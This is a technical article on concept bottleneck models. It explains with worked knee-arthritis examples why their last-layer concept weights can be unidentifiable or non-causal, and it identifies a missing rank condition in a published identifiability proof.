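# Concept weights in concept bottleneck models: identifiability and causal interpretation

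## Concept bottleneck models and the weights read as explanations

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two stages. The first stage maps an input, such as an X-ray, to a short list of quantities that people have names for, such as the severity of bone spurs. These quantities are called concepts, and the layer that holds them is the bottleneck. The second stage uses only the concepts to predict a label, such as arthritis severity. In most CBMs the second stage is a single linear layer, which assigns a number, the concept weight, to each pair of concept and label. People read these weights as explanations. If the weight from bone spurs to arthritis severity is large and positive, they conclude that bone spurs matter a lot.

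*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the architecture its present form, but the idea is older. By 2009, researchers had built face and animal recognizers on hand-picked attributes, though networks that go straight from pixels to label soon became more accurate. The 2020 method turns such a network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss term that pulls each unit towards the recorded value of its concept. Training therefore needs examples with an input x, concept labels c and a final label y, while prediction at test time needs only x.

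Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model uses knee X-rays (36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative) to predict ten clinical findings that radiologists had scored, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. From these findings it predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's scale of arthritis severity, which had four levels in their version. In the second, the model uses 11,788 bird photographs to predict 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and from these it predicts the bird's species, out of 200. They set the attribute labels by species, so every crow in the training data has the same labels.

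### Three ways to train the two stages

Write g for the stage that turns an input into concept values, and f for the stage that turns concept values into a label.

In independent training, the researcher fits g to predict the recorded concepts from the inputs, and separately fits f to predict the label from the recorded concepts. The two are combined only at test time, when f receives g's output for a new X-ray instead of the radiologist's scores used in training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this scheme keeps the closest tie between concepts and their human meaning but tends to predict worse, because f was not trained on g's errors.

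Sequential training removes that mismatch. The researcher fits g first, exactly as before, and then fits f on the predictions of g.

Joint training fits both stages at once by minimizing a single sum over the training examples i:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \gamma \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the label, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept j, and the factor γ > 0 sets how much concept errors count relative to label error. (Koh and colleagues write λ for it.) At γ = 0 the concept term vanishes, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As γ grows without bound, no reduction in label error can offset a worse concept prediction, and joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, g may deviate from the recorded concepts where this helps f predict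 the label.

The choice of training scheme made little difference on the knee X-rays and more on the bird photographs. On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues measured a root mean square error in the grade of 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, against 0.441 for a standard network without concept labels. On the birds, independent and sequential training misclassified about 24% of the photographs, joint training 19.9%, and the standard network 17.5%. Joint training also had a slightly lower concept error, 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two schemes. But concept error on the birds counts only whether a yes-or-no answer is right, and a unit's value can vary considerably, and carry extra information about the species (leakage), without changing the answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on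 CBMs, identifies leakage as a known risk of joint training. The error rates alone cannot show whether leakage accounts for joint training's four-point gain here. The survey finds that joint and sequential training are both widely used and that no scheme is dominant.

For the bird models, the training scheme also changes the unit of a weight. Under independent training, f receives a 0 or a 1 for "black wing", and the weight is the amount a black wing adds to a species' score. Under sequential and joint training, f receives the logit, an unbounded score that a sigmoid function would turn into a probability, and the weight is the amount added per unit of logit. The same weight on the same attribute could therefore mean different things in two bird models.

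### Reading the last layer like a regression

A linear last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the concept values:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\,\hat c_k$$

When f is linear, raising concept k by one unit changes output i by $a_{ik}$, whatever values the other concepts have. With a more flexible f, the size of the change depends on those other values, and no single number describes it. This difference is much of the reason linear layers are, as Knab and colleagues report, by far the most popular choice for the second stage, since the user should see both which concepts the model detected and how they contributed to the decision. *Concept frustration* (2026) likewise calls the CBM directly interpretable because its predictions are linear functions of labelled concepts.

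The arithmetic is the same as in a regression table, and readers tend to interpret the weights as they would regression coefficients. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, expect that humans should be able to read a last-layer weight as the effect of its concept on the output, "similar to coefficients of linear regression". In their example, the knee task, the weights would let a reader understand how clinical findings affect the predicted grade "based on the correlation". The passage uses "effect" and "correlation" within two sentences of each other, as if they meant the same thing.

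The illustration fits the original knee model only loosely, because f in that model was a small three-layer network, which has no concept weights in the sense used here. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds. They also tested a linear layer on the knees and found similar accuracy, but correcting the concepts by hand at test time helped less than it did with the three-layer network.

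A more serious difference from ordinary regression is that the explanatory variables in a jointly trained CBM are outputs of a network, which the optimizer adjusts together with the coefficients. In ordinary regression, the variables have usually been measured beforehand and stay fixed while the coefficients are fitted. Joint training allows a change in the network to compensate for a change in the coefficients, and vice versa. The extent of this compensation depends on how tightly the concept labels constrain the network.

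Despite these problems, researchers still publish the weights as results. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a CBM on 508 colonoscopy images, with a linear layer mapping 62 concepts to three classes of polyp. They show all 186 weights, averaged over five cross-validation fits, and report that the classifier learned "clinically plausible associations", in which pale surfaces and flat shapes count towards sessile serrated lesions, and dead tissue and irregular vessels count towards malignancy.

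Several details of the study weaken that reading, and Ji and colleagues are open about most of them. The concept targets came from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on pairs of biomedical images and text, which scored patches of each image against a written description of each concept. No clinician labelled the concepts. When the researchers set one concept at a time to zero, in a version of the model with a weaker concept loss, the macro F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the classes) changed by between −0.80 and +0.40 percentage points. For most of the ten most influential concepts, the drop was no larger than its standard deviation across the five fits. The researchers call these tests functional probes and decline to call them causal. With the concept loss switched off, the model still reached an F1 of 92.90%, against 94.39% at γ = 1 in the same series of runs. That version also has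 62 units and 186 weights, so its weight matrix could be labelled with the same clinical names, even though they would have no connection to the units.

*Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification* multiplies each weight by the concept's score in a given image to get that concept's "contribution" to a class. The model's last layer is sparse, meaning that training pushes most weights to exactly zero. With the sparsity set at four concepts, the study reports that gray feathers, a yellow breast, slender legs and black wings determine the class Western Meadowlark, a songbird. These attributes are sensible for that bird, but the researchers chose the number four, and a fit limited to so few concepts has to drop attributes that usually occur together with the ones it keeps. A zero weight is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is irrelevant.

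### The linear model and three definitions

To ask precisely what the data fix, it helps to have a model simple enough to solve. Hayashi and Sawada reduce the CBM to two matrices:

$$c = Bx, \qquad y = ABx$$

The input x is a list of N numbers, the concepts c a list of K numbers and the output y a list of M numbers. The K by N matrix B plays the part of g, and the M by K matrix A plays the part of f. The entry $a_{ik}$ of A is the concept weight from concept k to output i. A subscript 0 marks the true values, $A_0$ and $B_0$, that generated the data. Real data scatter around these equations, and Hayashi and Sawada let them scatter normally:

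$$p(y, c \mid A, B, x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\|y-ABx\|^2\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|c-Bx\|^2\Big)$$

The negative logarithm of this density equals the joint loss with squared errors, up to a factor of one half and a constant, so minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood. The noise has variance 1 in each output and 1/γ in each concept label, so choosing a large γ also means assuming that the concept labels have little noise.

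The density assumes that the noise in c and the noise in y are independent given x, so y depends on the noiseless values Bx rather than on the annotator's labels c. In the linear analysis that Koh and colleagues sketch, y is instead a noisy function of c itself. The two versions agree when the concept labels contain no noise.

Three terms describe what data can and cannot determine about A and B. The smallest case illustrates all three. It has one input, one bottleneck unit, one output and no concept labels, so y = abx plus noise, where a and b are single numbers.

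A parameter is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. In the small case, the product ab is identifiable, provided x varies, but the weight a is not. The definition assumes we know the whole distribution, as if the sample were infinite, so more data of the same kind cannot make a parameter identifiable, though a different kind of data can. Identifiability therefore depends on whether we observe only x and y or also c.

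The *fibre* over a distribution is the set of all parameter values that produce it. If the true product is 2, the fibre is the hyperbola ab = 2, which contains points such as (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−4, −½). Hayashi and Sawada describe the same set as the zeros of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. A model is identifiable as a whole when every fibre is a single point.

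A *symmetry group* is a group of parameter transformations that leave the model's distribution unchanged. In the small case, each transformation divides a by a nonzero number t and multiplies b by t, and the nonzero numbers form the group. These transformations can take any point on the hyperbola to any other. A symmetry group does not always connect the whole fibre, however. If the true product is 0, the fibre consists of both coordinate axes, and no rescaling takes the point (a, b) = (0, 1) to (1, 0).

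### A knee with two concepts

The following example is artificial, but its components are typical. Clinicians grade knee arthritis largely by two X-ray findings, osteophytes (bone spurs) and narrowing of the joint space. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* describes the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, on which grade 2 means definite osteophytes with possible narrowing, and grade 4 means large osteophytes, marked narrowing, and severe hardening and deformity of the bone.

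Let there be two inputs, two concepts and one output (N = K = 2, M = 1). Concept 1 is bone spurs and concept 2 is joint-space narrowing, and each input happens to measure one of them directly:

$$B_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = 2x_1 + x_2$$

With a weight of 2 on bone spurs and 1 on narrowing, a knee that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing has severity 5. A clinician who reads these weights like regression coefficients would conclude that one more unit of bone spur goes with two more units of severity at equal narrowing, and that a unit of spur counts twice as much as a unit of narrowing.

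Without concept labels, the data may not determine these weights. Suppose training ended with the two units swapped, so that the first represented narrowing and the second represented spurs. The weights would be (1, 2), and the predicted severity of every knee would stay the same. Someone who assumed the units were in the intended order would wrongly conclude that narrowing counts twice as much as spurs. Concept labels rule out this swap. Identifiability concerns what else they rule out and which ambiguities remain when some labels are missing.

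Even if the data uniquely determine the weights (2, 1), the 2 may not be a causal effect, so growing or removing a bone spur may not change the severity by that amount. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may correlate closely with arthritis grade. A CBM can use that correlation to improve its predictions by giving swelling a substantial weight, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient osteoarthritis.

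## Symmetries of a linear bottleneck without concept labels

Without concept labels, the linear model is y = ABx plus noise, and nothing in the data ties a bottleneck unit to bone spurs or to anything else. If the inputs vary in every direction, the distribution of the data determines the product AB, but many pairs of matrices have the same product. Choose any invertible K by K matrix G, replace A by AG⁻¹ and replace B by GB. Then

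$$(AG^{-1})(GB) = AB,$$

so every prediction stays the same. The invertible K by K matrices form the group GL(K), which does for K units what rescaling by t does for one. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey, list GL(K) as the symmetry of any two adjacent linear layers. If the layers have bias terms, G must multiply the first layer's bias as well.

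In the knee example, $B_0$ is the identity matrix and the weights are (2, 1). Take

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_0G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit now holds the sum of the spurs and narrowing scores, and the second still holds the narrowing score. For the knee that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing, the units take the values 4 and 3. The predicted severity is 2·4 − 3 = 5, the same as with the original weights.

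The second unit equals joint-space narrowing in both models, but its weight changes from 1 to −1. A weight gives the change in the output when one unit rises by 1 and the other units stay fixed. If the sum of spurs and narrowing stays fixed, raising narrowing by 1 lowers spurs by 1, so severity changes by 1 − 2 = −1. A unit's weight therefore depends on what the other units represent, so checking that the unit tracks its concept is not enough to interpret its weight.

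G can change more than the sign of the weights. An invertible matrix can turn any nonzero list of numbers into any other of the same length, so some choice of G produces the weights (1000, −3), and another produces (0, 1). The data rule out only (0, 0), which would give every knee the same severity.

### Why there are no other changes at full rank

When AB has rank K, which requires at least K inputs and K outputs, these transformations produce every pair with the same product. Let A′B′ = AB. The columns of A and the columns of A′ both span the K-dimensional column space of AB, so A′ = AH for exactly one invertible matrix H. Then AB = AHB′, and since the columns of A are linearly independent, B = HB′. Setting G = H⁻¹ gives A′ = AG⁻¹ and B′ = GB.

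Each point of the fibre thus corresponds to one matrix G. The K² entries of an invertible matrix can vary independently, at least by small amounts, so the fibre has dimension K². The argument requires only that the layers on either side of the bottleneck be linear, so the symmetry also exists in a deep network that computes its bottleneck units as a linear function of its last features and passes them to a linear label layer. With 112 linearly independent units, the number of concepts in the bird task, the symmetry has 112² = 12,544 dimensions.

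The data contain some information about A. If one output's row of weights is the sum of two other rows, that relation still holds after applying any G. But such relations are between outputs and do not rank the concepts.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, prove that the fibre at rank K has two connected pieces, one where the matrix G has positive determinant and one where it has negative determinant. The matrix that swaps two units has determinant −1, so any continuous change of the parameters from the intended order to the swapped order must change the model's predictions along the way.

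### When the product has lower rank

The knee example has one output, so its product AB has rank 1 although K = 2, and the argument above does not cover it. Some parameters that fit lie outside the reach of GL(2). For any number t, the choice

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the right severity. The first unit computes severity by itself, and the second is always zero, which is why its weight t can be anything. No G leads here from the original parameters, because $GB_0$ is always invertible and this B is not. In other words, the fibre is larger than a single orbit, the set of points that a group can reach from one starting point.

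In this example the additional points join the orbit smoothly. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) proves that the fibre is smooth whenever the rank of AB equals the smallest of M, K and N, as it does here, where both are 1. The model has six parameters and must satisfy two equations, so the fibre has four dimensions. It is also connected, by the theorem of Trager and colleagues, so a continuous path runs from the intended order of the units to the swapped order. Every nonzero pair of weights fits with a suitable B, so the weights can move along the line from (2, 1) to (1, 2). At the midpoint both weights are 1.5, and each unit can hold one third of the severity.

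Singular points appear when the rank falls below all three widths. Suppose the model also predicts a pain score that is always exactly twice the severity. Then

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, while M, K and N are all 2. At least one of A and B must now be singular. If B is invertible, it can be any invertible matrix, and it fixes A. The original parameters are of this kind. If A is invertible, it too can be any invertible matrix, and it fixes B, whose two rows are then both multiples of (2, 1). Both units hold a multiple of severity, and any invertible matrix of weights fits.

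Each of these sheets has four dimensions, and they meet where A and B both have rank 1. No G leads from one sheet to the other, because multiplying by G changes neither the rank of A nor that of B. To check that the meeting points are singular, one can count the directions in which a small change leaves the product unchanged to first order. Trager and colleagues give the number of independent directions in which the product does change as

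$$N\,\mathrm{rank}(A) + M\,\mathrm{rank}(B) - \mathrm{rank}(A)\,\mathrm{rank}(B).$$

If B is invertible and A has rank 1, this is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. The model has eight parameters, so four flat directions remain, which matches the dimension of the sheet. If A and B both have rank 1, this is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so five flat directions remain, one more than a smooth four-dimensional surface can have.

In the extreme case, where the product is zero, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi find that the fibre for pairs of 2 by 2 matrices has three pieces. In two of them, one matrix is zero and the other is free, so each piece has four dimensions. In the third, both matrices are singular, and the piece has five dimensions, while an orbit of GL(2) has at most four. The shape of the fibre also affects the learning coefficient, which sets the leading term of expected Bayesian generalization error.

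### Penalties and activation functions

Models are often trained with a penalty on the size of the weights or a nonlinear activation function on each unit. Both reduce the symmetry. An activation function changes which functions the network can represent, and therefore changes the fibre. A penalty leaves the fibre unchanged and ranks its points by the size of their weights, so any resulting preference among them comes from the penalty and not from the data.

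| Added to the linear model | Transformations that remain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All of GL(K) | G cancels in the product. |
| Equal squared-norm penalties on A and B | Rotations and reflections | They preserve every sum of squares; any other G changes some of them. |
| Squared-norm penalties that differ between units | Reflections, at the best fits | Rotating the units changes how much weight falls under each penalty. |
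| Absolute-value penalties on A and B | Generically, signed permutations | Only reordering and sign changes preserve every sum of absolute values. |
| ReLU units | At least permutations and positive rescalings | max(0, gz) = g·max(0, z) for positive g, but not for negative g. |
| tanh units | Permutations and sign flips | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and the bend in the curve fixes the scale. |

The results on squared norms come from linear networks without concepts. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that, in networks that reproduce their own input through a narrow layer, squared-norm penalties reduce the symmetry group from GL(K) to the orthogonal group, which consists of rotations and reflections. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) reports the same reduction at each hidden layer of deeper linear networks. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover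 the principal components, eventually* (2020), penalties of unequal strength also remove the rotational symmetry, leaving only reflections at the global minima.

The row on absolute values follows from the shape formed by all lists of K numbers whose absolute values sum to at most 1, which is a diamond when K = 2. If G preserves the sum of absolute values for every B, it must map this shape onto itself, and so must map corners to corners. Each corner has one entry equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0, so G can only reorder units and flip their signs. The row includes "generically" because particular matrices may still have equal penalties by coincidence. A penalty on A alone would achieve much less, because the optimizer could make the weights arbitrarily small and enlarge the units to compensate.

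A smaller group does not bring the weights closer to their intended meaning, as the one-output knee shows. The original solution, with weights (2, 1) and B equal to the identity, has a sum of squares of 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Writing ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries, every exact fit satisfies

$$\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\|A\|\,\|B\| \;\ge\; 2\,\|AB\| = 2\sqrt5 \approx 4.47.$$

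A model reaches this minimum only if B has rank 1, so that each unit holds a multiple of the severity. The weights can then lie anywhere on a circle of radius about 1.50, for instance at (1.50, 0) or (−1.06, 1.06). With absolute values, the original solution has a penalty of 5, and the minimum is 2√3 ≈ 3.46, where one unit holds all of the severity with weight √3 or −√3 and the other has weight 0. This penalty determines the weights up to order and sign, but they carry no information about the relative importance of spurs and narrowing.

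### When the lists for tanh and ReLU are complete

Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it connects any two parameter settings that give the same function. For tanh networks, the list of symmetries in the table is complete under known conditions. Conditions are needed because a unit with no outgoing weight can have any incoming weights without changing the function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) traces all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture to the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

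Symmetries are harder to characterize in ReLU networks. The survey reports that with one hidden layer, permutations and positive rescalings of the units are the only symmetries unless two units switch on along the same boundary. Deeper networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves that every architecture where no layer is narrower than the input has some parameters without hidden symmetries, but a bottleneck is usually narrower than the input. In the paper's experiments, the probability that a randomly initialized network had no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 with depth and rose towards 1 with width and input dimension.

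Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, treat the narrow case directly. Their networks have two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. For generic parameters, meaning all but some coincidental values, they show that the signs of the second layer's weights and biases decide whether the usual list is complete. Three sign patterns create additional freedom:

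- **All negative.** The first layer's outputs are never negative, so a second-layer unit with only negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. Its outgoing weights are arbitrary.
- **All positive.** A unit with only positive weights and a positive bias never switches off, and so behaves as a linear unit.
- **One shared positive input.** If every second-layer unit has a positive weight on the same first-layer unit, and all its other weights and its bias are negative, a shift in that first-layer unit's bias can cancel against the second layer's biases. For example, max(0, max(0, z) − 1) equals max(0, max(0, z + 1) − 2) for every z.

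If the second hidden layer holds the concepts, the shift in biases doesn't affect the concept weights, because it leaves the last layer unchanged. Units that are always on can change the concept weights without changing the predictions, because two or more of them can mix with one another as linear units do, as long as the mixtures stay positive. In the knee example, if the units are ReLUs and the findings, like real severity scores, are never negative, then spurs plus narrowing is never negative either. Both units therefore stay on, and the weights (2, 1) and (2, −1) again give identical predictions.

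When some units are always on, another unit can reverse its meaning while its outgoing weight stays the same, because max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z. The unit switches from z to −z, and the always-on units supply the missing linear term. With one output, two always-on units are enough.

If signs are random, the sign conditions make such freedom less common in wider layers. With two units in each hidden layer, 17 of every 32 sign patterns leave only permutations and rescalings, and with ten units in each layer about 99% do. But training does not choose signs at random, and a concept detector that adds up evidence from several features could easily have all-positive weights. Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is also not enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct one in which every neighbouring pair is identifiable and the whole is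 not.

### Concepts as additional outputs

Concept labels do not remove the symmetry if they enter the network in the wrong place. In multitask training, the network predicts the concepts alongside the final label instead of passing the label prediction through them. Hayashi and Sawada write the linear version as

$$\begin{pmatrix} y \\ c \end{pmatrix} = UVx,$$

where V maps the inputs to H hidden units and U maps these units to the M outputs and the K concepts. The labels constrain the product UV, and any invertible H by H matrix G cancels in it as before. In a CBM the labels apply to the bottleneck values Bx themselves, so a change of G generally spoils the concept predictions.

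With two hidden units and the same G, the knee example becomes

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad UG^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows produce severity, spurs and narrowing, in that order. Both versions predict all three correctly for every knee, and the sign in the severity row flips just as it did without concept labels. Hayashi and Sawada find that the learning coefficient of the multitask network also follows the formula for an unlabelled linear network.

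The numbers in the severity row are weights from hidden units to severity, so they are not concept weights in any case. No entry of U or V connects a concept to the label, because the network outputs both. Hayashi and Sawada describe such a network's explanations as based on the co-occurrence of concepts and outputs, whereas a CBM's explanations rest on a regression from concepts to outputs.

The missing weights can sometimes be calculated. Let $U_y$ be the rows of U that produce the label and $U_c$ the rows that produce the concepts. If there are as many hidden units as concepts and $U_c$ is invertible, then $U_yU_c^{-1}$ is the same for every G, and in the knee example it equals (2, 1). This amounts to regressing the predicted severity on the predicted findings. With more hidden units than concepts, the regression may have no exact solution. If severity were $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, a multitask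 network with three hidden units could predict severity, spurs and narrowing perfectly, but no weighted sum of the two findings would reproduce its severity prediction.

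## When labelling every concept fixes the weights

Labelling every unit with a concept removes most of the freedom of the unlabelled model. Hayashi and Sawada prove a theorem to this effect for the linear model under joint training, and conclude that the model is regular, meaning identifiable as a whole. The last step of their proof needs an unstated condition. Without it, the concept weights can remain undetermined even when every concept is labelled.

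The theorem makes three assumptions that matter for identifiability. First, the data come from the model, with some true matrices $A_0$ and $B_0$. Second, the factor γ is greater than zero. Third, the matrix $\mathcal X = E[xx^\top]$, which holds the average product of every pair of inputs, is positive definite. This means that no weighted sum of the inputs is zero for every X-ray unless all the weights are zero. If the inputs have mean zero, $\mathcal X$ is their covariance matrix. Hayashi and Sawada also require a closed and bounded parameter set, but only their Bayesian results depend on that.

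### The proof

The proof asks where the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is zero. For two normal distributions with the same variance, this divergence is half the squared distance between their means, divided by the variance. The outputs have variance 1 and the concept labels have variance 1/γ, so after averaging over the inputs the divergence is

$$D(A,B) = \tfrac12\,E\|(AB-A_0B_0)x\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,E\|(B-B_0)x\|^2 .$$

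The next step removes x. Let μ and ν be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\mathcal X$. For any matrix C with N columns,

$$\mu\|C\|^2 \;\le\; E\|Cx\|^2 \;\le\; \nu\|C\|^2 ,$$

and μ is positive because $\mathcal X$ is positive definite. Applying this to both terms shows that D(A, B) lies between two positive multiples of

$$\|AB-A_0B_0\|^2+\|B-B_0\|^2 .$$

The multiples are ½μ·min(1, γ) and ½ν·max(1, γ). The two expressions are equivalent in this sense, so they are zero at the same parameters.

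A sum of two squares is zero only if both are zero. The concept term therefore forces $B = B_0$, and the label term forces $AB = A_0B_0$. Substituting $B_0$ for B gives

$$AB_0 = A_0B_0 ,$$

from which Hayashi and Sawada conclude that $A = A_0$.

This conclusion is correct in the two-concept knee example, where $B_0$ is the identity matrix and $AB_0 = A_0B_0$ gives $A = (2, 1)$. The alternative weights $(2, -1)$ required the first unit to hold the sum of spurs and narrowing. That unit now differs from its label by $x_2$ on every knee, which adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}E[x_2^2]$ to the divergence.

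With unlimited data, any positive γ fixes B, whether it is 0.001 or 1000. The freedom of GL(K) returns only at γ = 0. This assumes that the truth lies inside the model, because only then can both terms reach zero together. If severity also depended on something in the X-ray that the findings miss, joint training would have to balance the two terms, and the result would depend on γ.

### The condition on rank

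The equation $AB_0 = A_0B_0$ is equivalent to $(A-A_0)B_0 = 0$. If $B_0$ has rank $K$, its rows are linearly independent, and multiplying on the right by $B_0^\top(B_0B_0^\top)^{-1}$ gives $A = A_0$. Since $B_0$ has $N$ columns, it can have rank $K$ only if $K \le N$, so there can be at most as many concepts as inputs.

If $B_0$ has a lower rank, there are nonzero lists u of K numbers with $uB_0 = 0$. Adding such a list to a row of A changes no prediction. These lists form a space of dimension $K-\operatorname{rank}B_0$, and each of the M rows of A can receive a different one. The concept weights are therefore free in

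$$M\,(K-\operatorname{rank}B_0)$$

directions, although the labels have fixed B completely. The theorem holds with the added condition that $B_0$ has rank K. Hayashi and Sawada derive the model's learning coefficient from the theorem, so that derivation needs the condition too.

Their figures appear to violate this condition. They plot learning coefficients for M = 10 outputs and N = 1 input, in one case against a growing number of concepts. A single input limits $B_0$ to rank 1, so with three concepts, A would have 20 free directions among its 30 entries. However, N = 1 may be a mistake. Hayashi's (2023) talk slides, *Singular Learning Theory of Interpretable Parameter Restriction*, label the panels of the same comparison with true ranks as high as 7, which no network with one input can have.

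Two later accounts also omit the condition. The slides state that the three-layered linear CBM is regular and describe the concept observations as completely separating the weights. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) restates the result for the fully labelled model, again for any number of inputs and concepts. Its reference list gives the 2023 paper as submitted to *Neurocomputing*, and a published version might include the condition.

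In practice, N is rarely too small. Hayashi and Sawada suggest applying the linear theory to the last part of a deep network, using the features of a frozen, pretrained network as the inputs x. Such networks commonly produce hundreds or thousands of features, and most concept lists are shorter than that. A low rank is more likely to occur because the concepts themselves satisfy an exact linear relation.

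For A alone, the assumption on the inputs is stronger than necessary. The divergence is zero exactly when $(B-B_0)x = 0$ and $(A-A_0)B_0x = 0$ for essentially every input that occurs. The data therefore determine A if and only if the K by K matrix

$$B_0\,\mathcal X\,B_0^\top$$

is invertible, meaning that no weighted sum of the noiseless concept values is always zero. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a single concept equals that value and has weight 2. The matrix $\mathcal X$ is then singular, and B could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½). All three give the same concept value for every image, so the weight is 2 in each case.

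### A concept that is the sum of two others

Add a third finding to the knee example, a total damage score equal to spurs plus narrowing. Annotators label all three. The true matrices are now

$$B_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$B_0$ has three rows but rank 2, and the list u = (1, 1, −1) satisfies $uB_0 = 0$. The single row of weights is therefore free in one direction. For every number t,

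$$\begin{pmatrix}2-t&1-t&t\end{pmatrix}B_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All of these weight vectors predict the same severity for any given knee. The table applies four of them to the knee that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing, and so 4 for total damage.

| t | Spurs | Narrowing | Total damage | Severity of the example knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 + 6 − 4 = 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 |
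| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 − 3 + 8 = 5 |

These vectors contradict one another if we read them as explanations. Narrowing looks irrelevant at t = 1 and protective at t = 2, while the total damage score looks protective at t = −1. Every unit holds exactly the finding its label names, so comparing the units with their labels would reveal no problem.

The data do not determine the weight on spurs because it measures the change in severity when spurs rise by 1 while narrowing and total damage stay the same, and no knee can change in that way. By contrast, when spurs rise by 1 and only narrowing stays the same, total damage also rises by 1, so severity changes by (2 − t) + t = 2 for every t. Likewise, severity changes by 1 when narrowing rises by 1 and spurs stay the same. In general, the data determine the product Av for a list v of changes in the concepts exactly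 when some change in the inputs can produce v, that is, when v lies in the column space of $B_0$.

Penalties do not help recover the intended weights. In this example, both the sum of squared weights, (2 − t)² + (1 − t)² + t², and the sum of absolute values are smallest at t = 1. With B held at $B_0$, a weak penalty of either kind on the label layer would therefore lead to weights close to (1, 0, 1), with a weight near zero on narrowing.

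Independent training also fails to fix the weights when the recorded concepts obey an exact linear relation. For example, if a computer calculates total damage by adding the other two scores, the weights are again (2 − t, 1 − t, t). Hayashi and Sawada call independent training "clearly" identifiable because it consists of two separate linear regressions, but a regression has unique coefficients only if no explanatory variable is an exact linear combination of the others.

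If a radiologist scores total damage separately and makes small errors, the recorded scores no longer add up exactly, and the regression has a unique answer. Whether that answer is right depends on what severity responds to. If it responds to the recorded scores, as in the linear analysis by Koh and colleagues, the regression recovers the true weights. If it responds to the noiseless findings, as in the joint density, the errors distort the weights. Suppose the errors in the three scores are independent and have the same variance σ². The regression coefficients are then

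$$A_0\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1},\qquad \Sigma=B_0\,\mathcal X\,B_0^\top ,$$

where I is the identity matrix. As σ² shrinks towards zero, they approach (1, 0, 1) whatever the true value of t, because the limit projects $A_0$ onto the column space of $B_0$. The estimate is unique, but nothing in the data favours it over other values of t.

Duplicate concepts are the simplest case of a linear relation. Hayashi's slides illustrate a bird CBM with a coefficient of 42 for black feathers and 7.2 for a black beak. If every bird in a data set had both attributes or neither, a regression on the recorded attributes would determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 49.2. The model would fit the data equally well with the two coefficients swapped. Concepts that nearly always occur together have unique weights in principle, but models with almost the same accuracy can still have very different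 weights for them.

### Wing colours and the intercept

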